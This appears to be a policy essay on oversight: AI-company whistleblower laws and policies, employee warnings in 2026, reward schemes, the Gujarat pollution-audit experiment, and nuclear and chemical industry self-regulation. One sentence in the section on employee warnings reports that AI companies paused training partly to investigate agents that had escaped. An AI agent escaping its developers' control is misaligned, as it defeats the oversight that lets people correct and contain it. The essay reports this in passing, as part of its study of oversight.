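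There is no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and protect reports of serious dangers as well as violations. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it. A month later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little sign of agreement on AI rules and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

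### Company policies and how companies behave

The Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies of the nine companies in its AI Safety Index on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, using international standards and some additions specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and the companies' survey responses. The table gives the average score and the scores for three of the items.

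| Company | Average | Exempts safety reports from secrecy agreements | Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | Protects responsible disclosure to the media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
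| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three averages are too close for the differences to matter much, but the companies' scores on individual items differ a good deal. Only Anthropic gets full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other. A company seems to need such a system to send an anonymous reporter the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta may have scored zero only because they have not described their systems.

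Google DeepMind's 10 for protecting disclosure to the media is less well supported than it appears, because it is based on what the company told the institute. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy, so a Google DeepMind employee thinking of calling a journalist could not look up the company's. In the survey, OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protects disclosure to outsiders, including regulators and journalists. Its added note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws, and the institute gave it half marks. OpenAI also said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, and that it still has mutual non-disparagement agreements with some individuals.

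Meta's case shows how little a written policy may reveal about a company's conduct. Meta scored 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits and 10 for confidentiality. But it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. At Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. An AI researcher thinking of speaking out would learn from the dispute what Meta is prepared to do, even though it isn't about dangerous AI models. The institute concluded that Meta's conduct undermines its reasonable scores and told the company to bring its culture into line with its policy.

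A company's conduct is better evidence than its policies, but it can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies discriminating. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty alone may discourage others from objecting. It also hurts innocent companies, because they cannot easily clear themselves.

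Companies could provide better evidence by publishing yearly statistics on their whistleblowing systems, as the institute says Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do. All nine AI companies scored zero for tracking how well their whistleblowing systems work and for checking whether people who reported suffered for it later.

### What employees said in 2026

Far more employees signed public warnings in 2026 than in 2024. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI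 endorsed the letter. Signing therefore carried little risk for their employees. The letter made it harder to dismiss the concern as a fringe view, but it disclosed nothing about how any company behaves.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September to say publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon's posts reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

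Two senior Anthropic employees then agreed with parts of this under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies tend to be more worried. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is the most useful, because it concerns the company's own work and was awkward for a business about to sell shares. It also fits the D+ that the index's reviewers had given Anthropic for existential safety. Both employees felt able to post, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates this kind of criticism, though warnings about the power of AI are also part of how the company presents itself.

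Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly because staff were increasingly concerned, but the companies also needed to investigate agents that had escaped. OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

All of this helps outsiders judge how worried insiders are about the industry, but it is much less useful for deciding which company manages its risks better. For that they need facts that somebody can check, such as the date of a warning and the name of the manager who received it, and confidentiality agreements cover those facts.

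### Paying people who report

Legal protection at best leaves whistleblowers no worse off, but some American laws also pay them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Most of the employees identified by name said they had lost their jobs or had their duties sharply changed as a result.

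Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Such suits are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

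The SEC has had a reward programme for whistleblowers since 2010. People who voluntarily provide original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, and they can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the agency. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken those rules.

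SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and its fines are too small to fund a useful one. Even a 30% share of the $1 million maximum fine would be $300,000, a fraction of what Kokotajlo put at risk. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested equity and sees a 50% chance of losing both the job and the equity by reporting. The expected loss of equity is $1 million. If the report has a 25% chance of leading to a fine, the reward has to be $4 million to offset that loss, and a 30% share would reach that amount only if the fine were more than $13 million. If better legal protection cut the chance of losing the job and equity to 10%, a reward of $800,000 and a fine of about $2.7 million would be enough.

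Raising the fines would give companies more reason to keep their promises vague, as in California, so it makes sense to strengthen protection for employees who speak up first. The SEC's programme may become more relevant as AI companies sell shares to the public. A developer that misleads investors about a serious safety problem may be breaking securities law, even if the problem itself breaks no law.

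Rewards that depend on a penalty don't cover most AI safety failures, because most break no law. An employee who learns that a company has tested a model carelessly, under a framework that commits it to very little, would receive nothing. Requiring a penalty does have the advantage that mistaken complaints earn no reward. Mistakes are likely, because one team may not know that another has already fixed a problem, and a frightening test result may have an innocent explanation. Some details should also stay secret for everyone's sake, including ways to get round a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons.

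A confidential recipient with technical expertise could sort sound complaints from mistaken ones without publishing anything dangerous. The Right to Warn letter asked for an independent organisation of this kind, but SB 53 sends employees to the attorney general, whose office has to find the expertise itself. The office must publish an anonymised summary of these reports every year from January 2027. If the summary shows very few reports, outsiders will not know whether employees had little to report, were afraid to report or were not covered by the law.

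## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the question of who pays the auditor

Employees who report a problem risk their jobs, and outside auditors who do so risk losing a client, because the organisation they examine usually chooses and pays them. Outsiders rarely learn what an honest audit would have found, so they cannot easily measure how much this conflict of interest distorts audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the distortion in industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change the terms on which auditors worked for about half of 473 industrial plants, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones.

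### A market for lenient audits

The Gujarat High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

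The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that filed none.

The price of an audit suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (then about $480), while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

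Akerlof's car buyers want a good car but cannot recognise one. Most of these plants had no use for an accurate audit, and the people who needed one, the regulator and the public, were not the customers. An auditor could win business by becoming known for leniency. (The researchers did find some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in this market.)

### Readings just under the limit

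To find out how much the plants were really polluting, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. The colleges arrived unannounced and sampled the same pollutants at the same points. For suspended particles in chimney gases, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within this limit and 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

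Honest readings can cluster under a limit if plants clean up just enough to comply, or if the regulator set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered too. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors reported, probably because an auditor needs a real measurement to prove that a plant is very clean but can invent a figure just under the limit without one. A very clean plant could therefore look no better in an auditor's report than one that was breaking the law.

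Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limit, while auditors reported about 85% as compliant. The gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false reports. This rate may not hold exactly for the whole market, because the researchers chose some of the plants to cover particular auditors.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

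In the reformed group, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their readings might be repeated, but not when.

In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to how close their readings were to the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, so average pay stayed the same.

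### More honest reports and somewhat cleaner plants

The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Average pollution combines several pollutants, so it is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely readings vary.

| Outcome | Old system | Change under the reform | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | 29% of readings | 23 points lower | 16 to 31 points lower |
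| Extra reports just under the limit, compared with the colleges' readings | 27% of readings | 19 points lower | 12 to 25 points lower |
| Average pollution, about six months after the last audits | 0.08 | 0.21 lower | 0.02 to 0.41 lower |
| Readings truly within the limit at that time | 57% | 3 points higher | 3 points lower to 8 points higher |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance and made the audits much better at distinguishing compliant readings from violations. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit under the old system and about 14% under the reform. The probability that a passed reading was actually within the limit would then have been 66% under the old system and 92% under the reform. The true figures are probably less favourable for both systems, because even an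 honest auditor will sometimes fail a plant that passes ten days later.

The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked in both groups of plants. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often in the reformed group. The reform therefore did not merely attract more honest auditors. The same comparison is less conclusive for the gap between auditors' and colleges' readings. The estimate is in the same direction, but there are too few data to rule out no effect.

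The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The pollution results come from only about half of the plants, because the rest were receiving extra inspections in a separate experiment. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for some of the effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and were also far above average on other pollutants.

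The share of readings within the limit barely changed because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, for example, biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of how much oxygen wastewater removes from a river) averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average at about 148.

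About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could legally close them for it. Among plants that did file, the estimated fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided filing, which would make the remaining ones look cleaner. If so, honest audits give plants more reason to skip the audit, so the regulator has to penalise a missing report at least as heavily as a bad one.

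### Which change mattered

The experiment is often relevant to arguments about who should pay auditors, but it cannot show what paying them from a central pool would achieve by itself. The researchers introduced central payment together with random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements, and had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the extra money or accept side payments from the plant. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets their fee fall below the cost of taking measurements, they will still skip the measurements.

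Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, while the other group saw no such jump. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution in the first year, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that repeat checks mattered. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not previously expected checks.

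### What extra inspections achieved

The same researchers tested a more obvious remedy in the separate experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit study. For half of them, the regulator doubled the rate of its own inspections and had to allocate the extra visits at random.

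The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) reports that the share of readings within the limit rose by only 3.7 percentage points from 61%, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Average pollution hardly changed. The regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, but this had no significant effect.

The audit reform did no better than extra inspections on compliance, and its advantage lies in average pollution. The confidence intervals for pollution in the two experiments overlap, so the evidence that better audits achieved more than extra inspections is not firm. But the researchers have a plausible explanation for why the inspections achieved so little. The regulator had its own view of which plants were worst, and the inspections it targeted found more extreme violators than random ones did. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half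 the plants normally received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on their model, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The regulator appears to judge plants on more than its own measurements. Plants that the researchers found to be at least five times over the limit later received about 0.7 more inspections a year than compliant plants, although the researchers had not shared their readings with the regulator. The regulator's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

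Random selection therefore helped in the audit experiment, where it prevented plants from choosing a friendly auditor and auditors from predicting which readings the colleges would repeat. It did little in the inspection experiment, where it sent officials to many plants that were not serious polluters. But officials who choose which plants to inspect may act on personal goals instead of policy, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL. A regulator could reasonably choose which organisations to examine and still assign auditors at random.

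### What the reform depended on

Four conditions in Gujarat helped the audit reform work. A second team could measure pollution in the same way soon after the first. The law set a numerical limit. The regulator could punish violators and often did; in the year before the experiment, it cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. More auditors wanted the work than the researchers needed, so the regulator could replace a dishonest one.

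The regulator's power to punish is the only condition for cleaner plants that Duflo and colleagues state explicitly. They expected a plant to cut pollution only if the penalties for an honest report of high pollution would cost it more than cleaning up. The pattern of penalties supports this. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, and plants over ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

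The researchers stress some form of monitoring as the most important condition for honest auditing. They think the fear of losing future work may have made higher pay more effective, but they do not call it essential. They do not discuss whether the reform could work without a measurable quantity or a legal limit. The repeat checks clearly needed something to measure, and an auditor of an AI company's safeguards would often have nothing equivalent to measure. The legal limit seems less important for honesty, because auditors were paid for matching the colleges' readings, whether or not a plant complied. But the regulator needed some standard to decide when to act.

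The researchers believe that all markets for outside audits share this conflict of interest, and they knew of none in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. They do not expect one design to suit every market. A financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, for example, so assignments might have to last longer than a year. They also warn that two years may have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they count only equipment among the costs of reducing pollution.

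In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits that include part of this package. The rules require random assignment of auditors and let the government ban those who falsify data. An agency must also monitor auditors' performance. The rules do not require repeat measurements or pay for accuracy, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. If the guidelines let owners choose their auditors, or set fees below the cost of measuring, the new system could have the same problems that the experiment found in the old one.

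## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Honest audits in Gujarat led to cleaner plants partly because a regulator could punish the worst polluters. In two American industries, companies set out to supervise one another after a disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. Operators of nuclear power stations founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies in the same industry know where to look for neglected maintenance and are hard to fool, but they also gain from reassuring the public, whether or not the industry has become safer.

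### How nuclear operators inspect one another

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes inspections in which a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other companies' plants, visits each plant about every two years. The team studies the plant's data beforehand, watches its operators work through exercises in a simulator, and examines areas such as maintenance, training and leadership. It judges the plant against standards that INPO and the industry write together, which often go beyond what the law requires. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, and they could take good ideas back to their own plants.

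At the end of the visit, the team privately gives the company's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced). The team often adds impressions that it could not fully document, so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects performance. The company replies with specific commitments, and later teams check whether the changes worked.

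INPO keeps the ratings from the public but uses them to put pressure on executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, describes how INPO showed chief executives the ratings at a closed annual meeting. An executive whose plant had a poor rating had to sit among people whose businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but it expected suspension to limit a company's ability to get insurance. The threat is believable because members let their collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), read INPO's reports and look for problems that could affect whether it will insure them. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's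 Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) notes that NEIL provides essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, so a company that lost its cover would have trouble replacing it.

### Better performance and a corroded reactor

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly, and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates among staff had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

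It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Companies also had a commercial reason to improve. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Much of what INPO asked for therefore probably paid for itself.

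Safety and output conflicted at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that the remaining layer was only a quarter of an inch thick. If it had broken, the loss of cooling water could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

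Staff had seen warning signs. In 1999 they had to clean deposits of boric acid and corrosion off the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years without needing to clean them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operator, FirstEnergy, thought the reddish-brown discolouration came from the coolers themselves. The company later admitted that it had recognised the individual problems but not their "collective significance".

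The regulator, the NRC, did no better, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that it had let Davis-Besse delay shutting down for an inspection of the vessel for cracked tubing. On the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that it rated the plant among the country's best performers and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016) calls this a well-deserved black eye.

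An NRC task force concluded that the near miss was preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its findings, blames the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to follow up on other plants' experience. Sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. The corrosion also lasted several years, so an INPO team probably visited at least once during that time without stopping it.

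Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, reported that INPO, in a confidential analysis leaked to the New York Times, blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem could be more widespread. INPO told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess how seriously it took safety, and investigate conditions that nobody could readily explain. INPO teams then checked what each plant had done. These measures were substantive, but they came only after the cavity was found in time by luck.

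According to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the regulator publicly fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and the company kept the plant shut until it had replaced the reactor lid and changed its safety culture.

### Chemical codes without inspectors

The chemical industry also had a collective reputation to repair. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. People who did not live near a plant rarely distinguished one company from another. Large companies concluded that they could do little about the industry's reputation alone.

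In 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies had to organise but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

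Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this leniency, because it often limits how far companies in an industry may punish one another.

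Executives could still embarrass companies that lagged behind at industry meetings, and companies could learn from one another. If these informal pressures worked, members should have cleaned up faster than non-members. Otherwise, a careless company could use membership to appear responsible, since its public commitments looked the same as other members'.

### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested this with emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most dangerous substances 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

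Companies whose plants were dirtier than predicted were more likely to be members in 1990, so outsiders who took membership as a sign of cleanliness would have been misled. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to be members.

Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it.

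The evidence that membership itself slowed progress is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, they still estimated that membership slowed improvement, but the effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study still gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made its members clean up faster.

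Companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that researchers cannot see. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to allow for this in a study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. A company joins on behalf of all its plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly change what Dow does in Louisiana. The researchers used influences of this kind to estimate the effect of membership separately from a plant's own reasons to pollute.

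They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants of non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of progress. The method could exaggerate the harm if a company that spends heavily in New Jersey has less left to spend in Louisiana. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution relative to plant size and found increases of 7–9% in only some of its calculations, and no average reduction. The evidence that membership brought no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

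The same researchers reached a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year. Their slides define a reportable accident as one that kills at least one person or puts three in hospital.

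The size of this effect is also uncertain. The larger estimate assumes that pressure on a company to reduce pollution does not itself prevent accidents, but new pollution equipment could also make a plant safer. Still, the programme might plausibly have reduced accidents and not emissions, because a company gains more from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys its own equipment, injures its staff and makes the news, so managers have good reason to use safety advice from other companies. Neighbours bear more of the harm from routine emissions.

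### What outside certification added

The association changed Responsible Care after this criticism. When Lenox presented further results in 2002, the association's representative replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The association also made independent certification compulsory. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research with Lenox had helped bring about the improvements.

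Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

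Certification may have achieved so little because auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its environmental goals rather than whether its emissions are low. According to Vidovic and colleagues, accredited firms visit the company's headquarters and some of its plants every three years to check that it has a system for setting and reviewing those goals. A company with modest goals and complete paperwork could therefore pass. If members choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the auditors also have the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

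By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care originally required, up from 13% in 1988. Certifying that members did these things could therefore do little to distinguish them from non-members, who by then had to do most of the same things.

### Why peer pressure was stronger in nuclear power

INPO's teams could see much more than a chemical company reported in its self-assessment. Their members had run reactors themselves, and they spent time in the plant watching its crews work. Responsible Care had no comparable visits at first, and the auditors who later certified companies had a narrower task. But INPO's access did not guarantee that it would recognise the danger at Davis-Besse, and finding a problem helps only if the company has a reason to fix it.

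Nuclear operators had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's problems. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill observed in 2011 that Three Mile Island had kept the American industry from expanding for more than thirty years. Operators also share the financial cost of a disaster. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* notes that NEIL, a mutual insurer, can charge each member an extra premium ten times its usual one. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes the operators insure each other.

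Bhopal harmed other chemical companies too, but far more companies shared the harm. Suppose one company could take a precaution that protects its whole industry's reputation, and this protection is worth $100 million. If the 27 nuclear companies that belonged to INPO in 2007 shared the benefit equally, each would gain about $3.7 million. If the 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's study did so, each would gain about $67,000. If the precaution cost $1 million, a nuclear company would gain by paying for it alone, but a chemical company would not. In practice, larger companies get a larger share of the benefit, which helps to explain why the largest chemical companies were keenest to join Responsible Care.

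Neither industry had expelled a member when these accounts appeared, so the difference lay in the potential consequences of losing membership. A nuclear operator without INPO membership might have lost its insurance, whereas a chemical company that left Responsible Care would have lost its place in a trade association that most chemical companies operated without joining. Only about 160 of the 1,500 companies belonged in 1996.

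INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO did not have to call on the NRC often, because every executive knew it could. Chemical companies also faced environmental regulators, but a poor self-assessment under Responsible Care did not lead to an inspection.

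Two industries are too few to show how much each of these conditions mattered. The certification studies provide a partial test, because certification gave outsiders more access but left members' shared risk and the weak threat of expulsion largely unchanged. The studies found no measurable effect, which suggests that such limited access is not enough.

After the disaster at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, the oil spill commission recommended that the oil industry learn from INPO, but its co-chair, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission also noted that the oil industry's trade association had spent years resisting compulsory safety management systems. INPO avoids that conflict of interest because it does not lobby for nuclear power. The chemical association, whose original purpose was to protect its members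 from harmful regulation, ran Responsible Care while continuing to defend the industry.

### What confidentiality costs the public

INPO's members agree to keep its reports confidential, to avoid involving them in lawsuits and not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. This lets a plant manager admit a weakness without helping a competitor or a litigant, and lets inspectors mention a suspicion they would hesitate to publish. Aviation's protected reports encourage candour for a similar reason, but INPO's findings can still have serious consequences for the company. Any penalty comes from people who can understand the findings. The company's chief executive has to answer to other executives, its insurer reads the report, and INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read it on site. INPO must also make sure that the NRC learns of any defect the company is legally required to report.

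People who live near a plant cannot see its rating. INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade, but outsiders could not check this or find out which plants had a 4. They learned how worried INPO was about Davis-Besse only because somebody leaked its analysis. They also cannot tell how often low ratings came before serious trouble, which would be the best evidence of whether the inspections work. INPO could publish ratings after a delay of perhaps ten years. Managers would have less to fear from an old rating than a current one, although some might still become more guarded.

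The public increasingly has to rely on trust. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if he is right, INPO has more influence when companies expect a strong regulator to act if they ignore it. Fewer NRC inspections would also give the public less independent evidence about whether INPO's confidence in a plant is justified.

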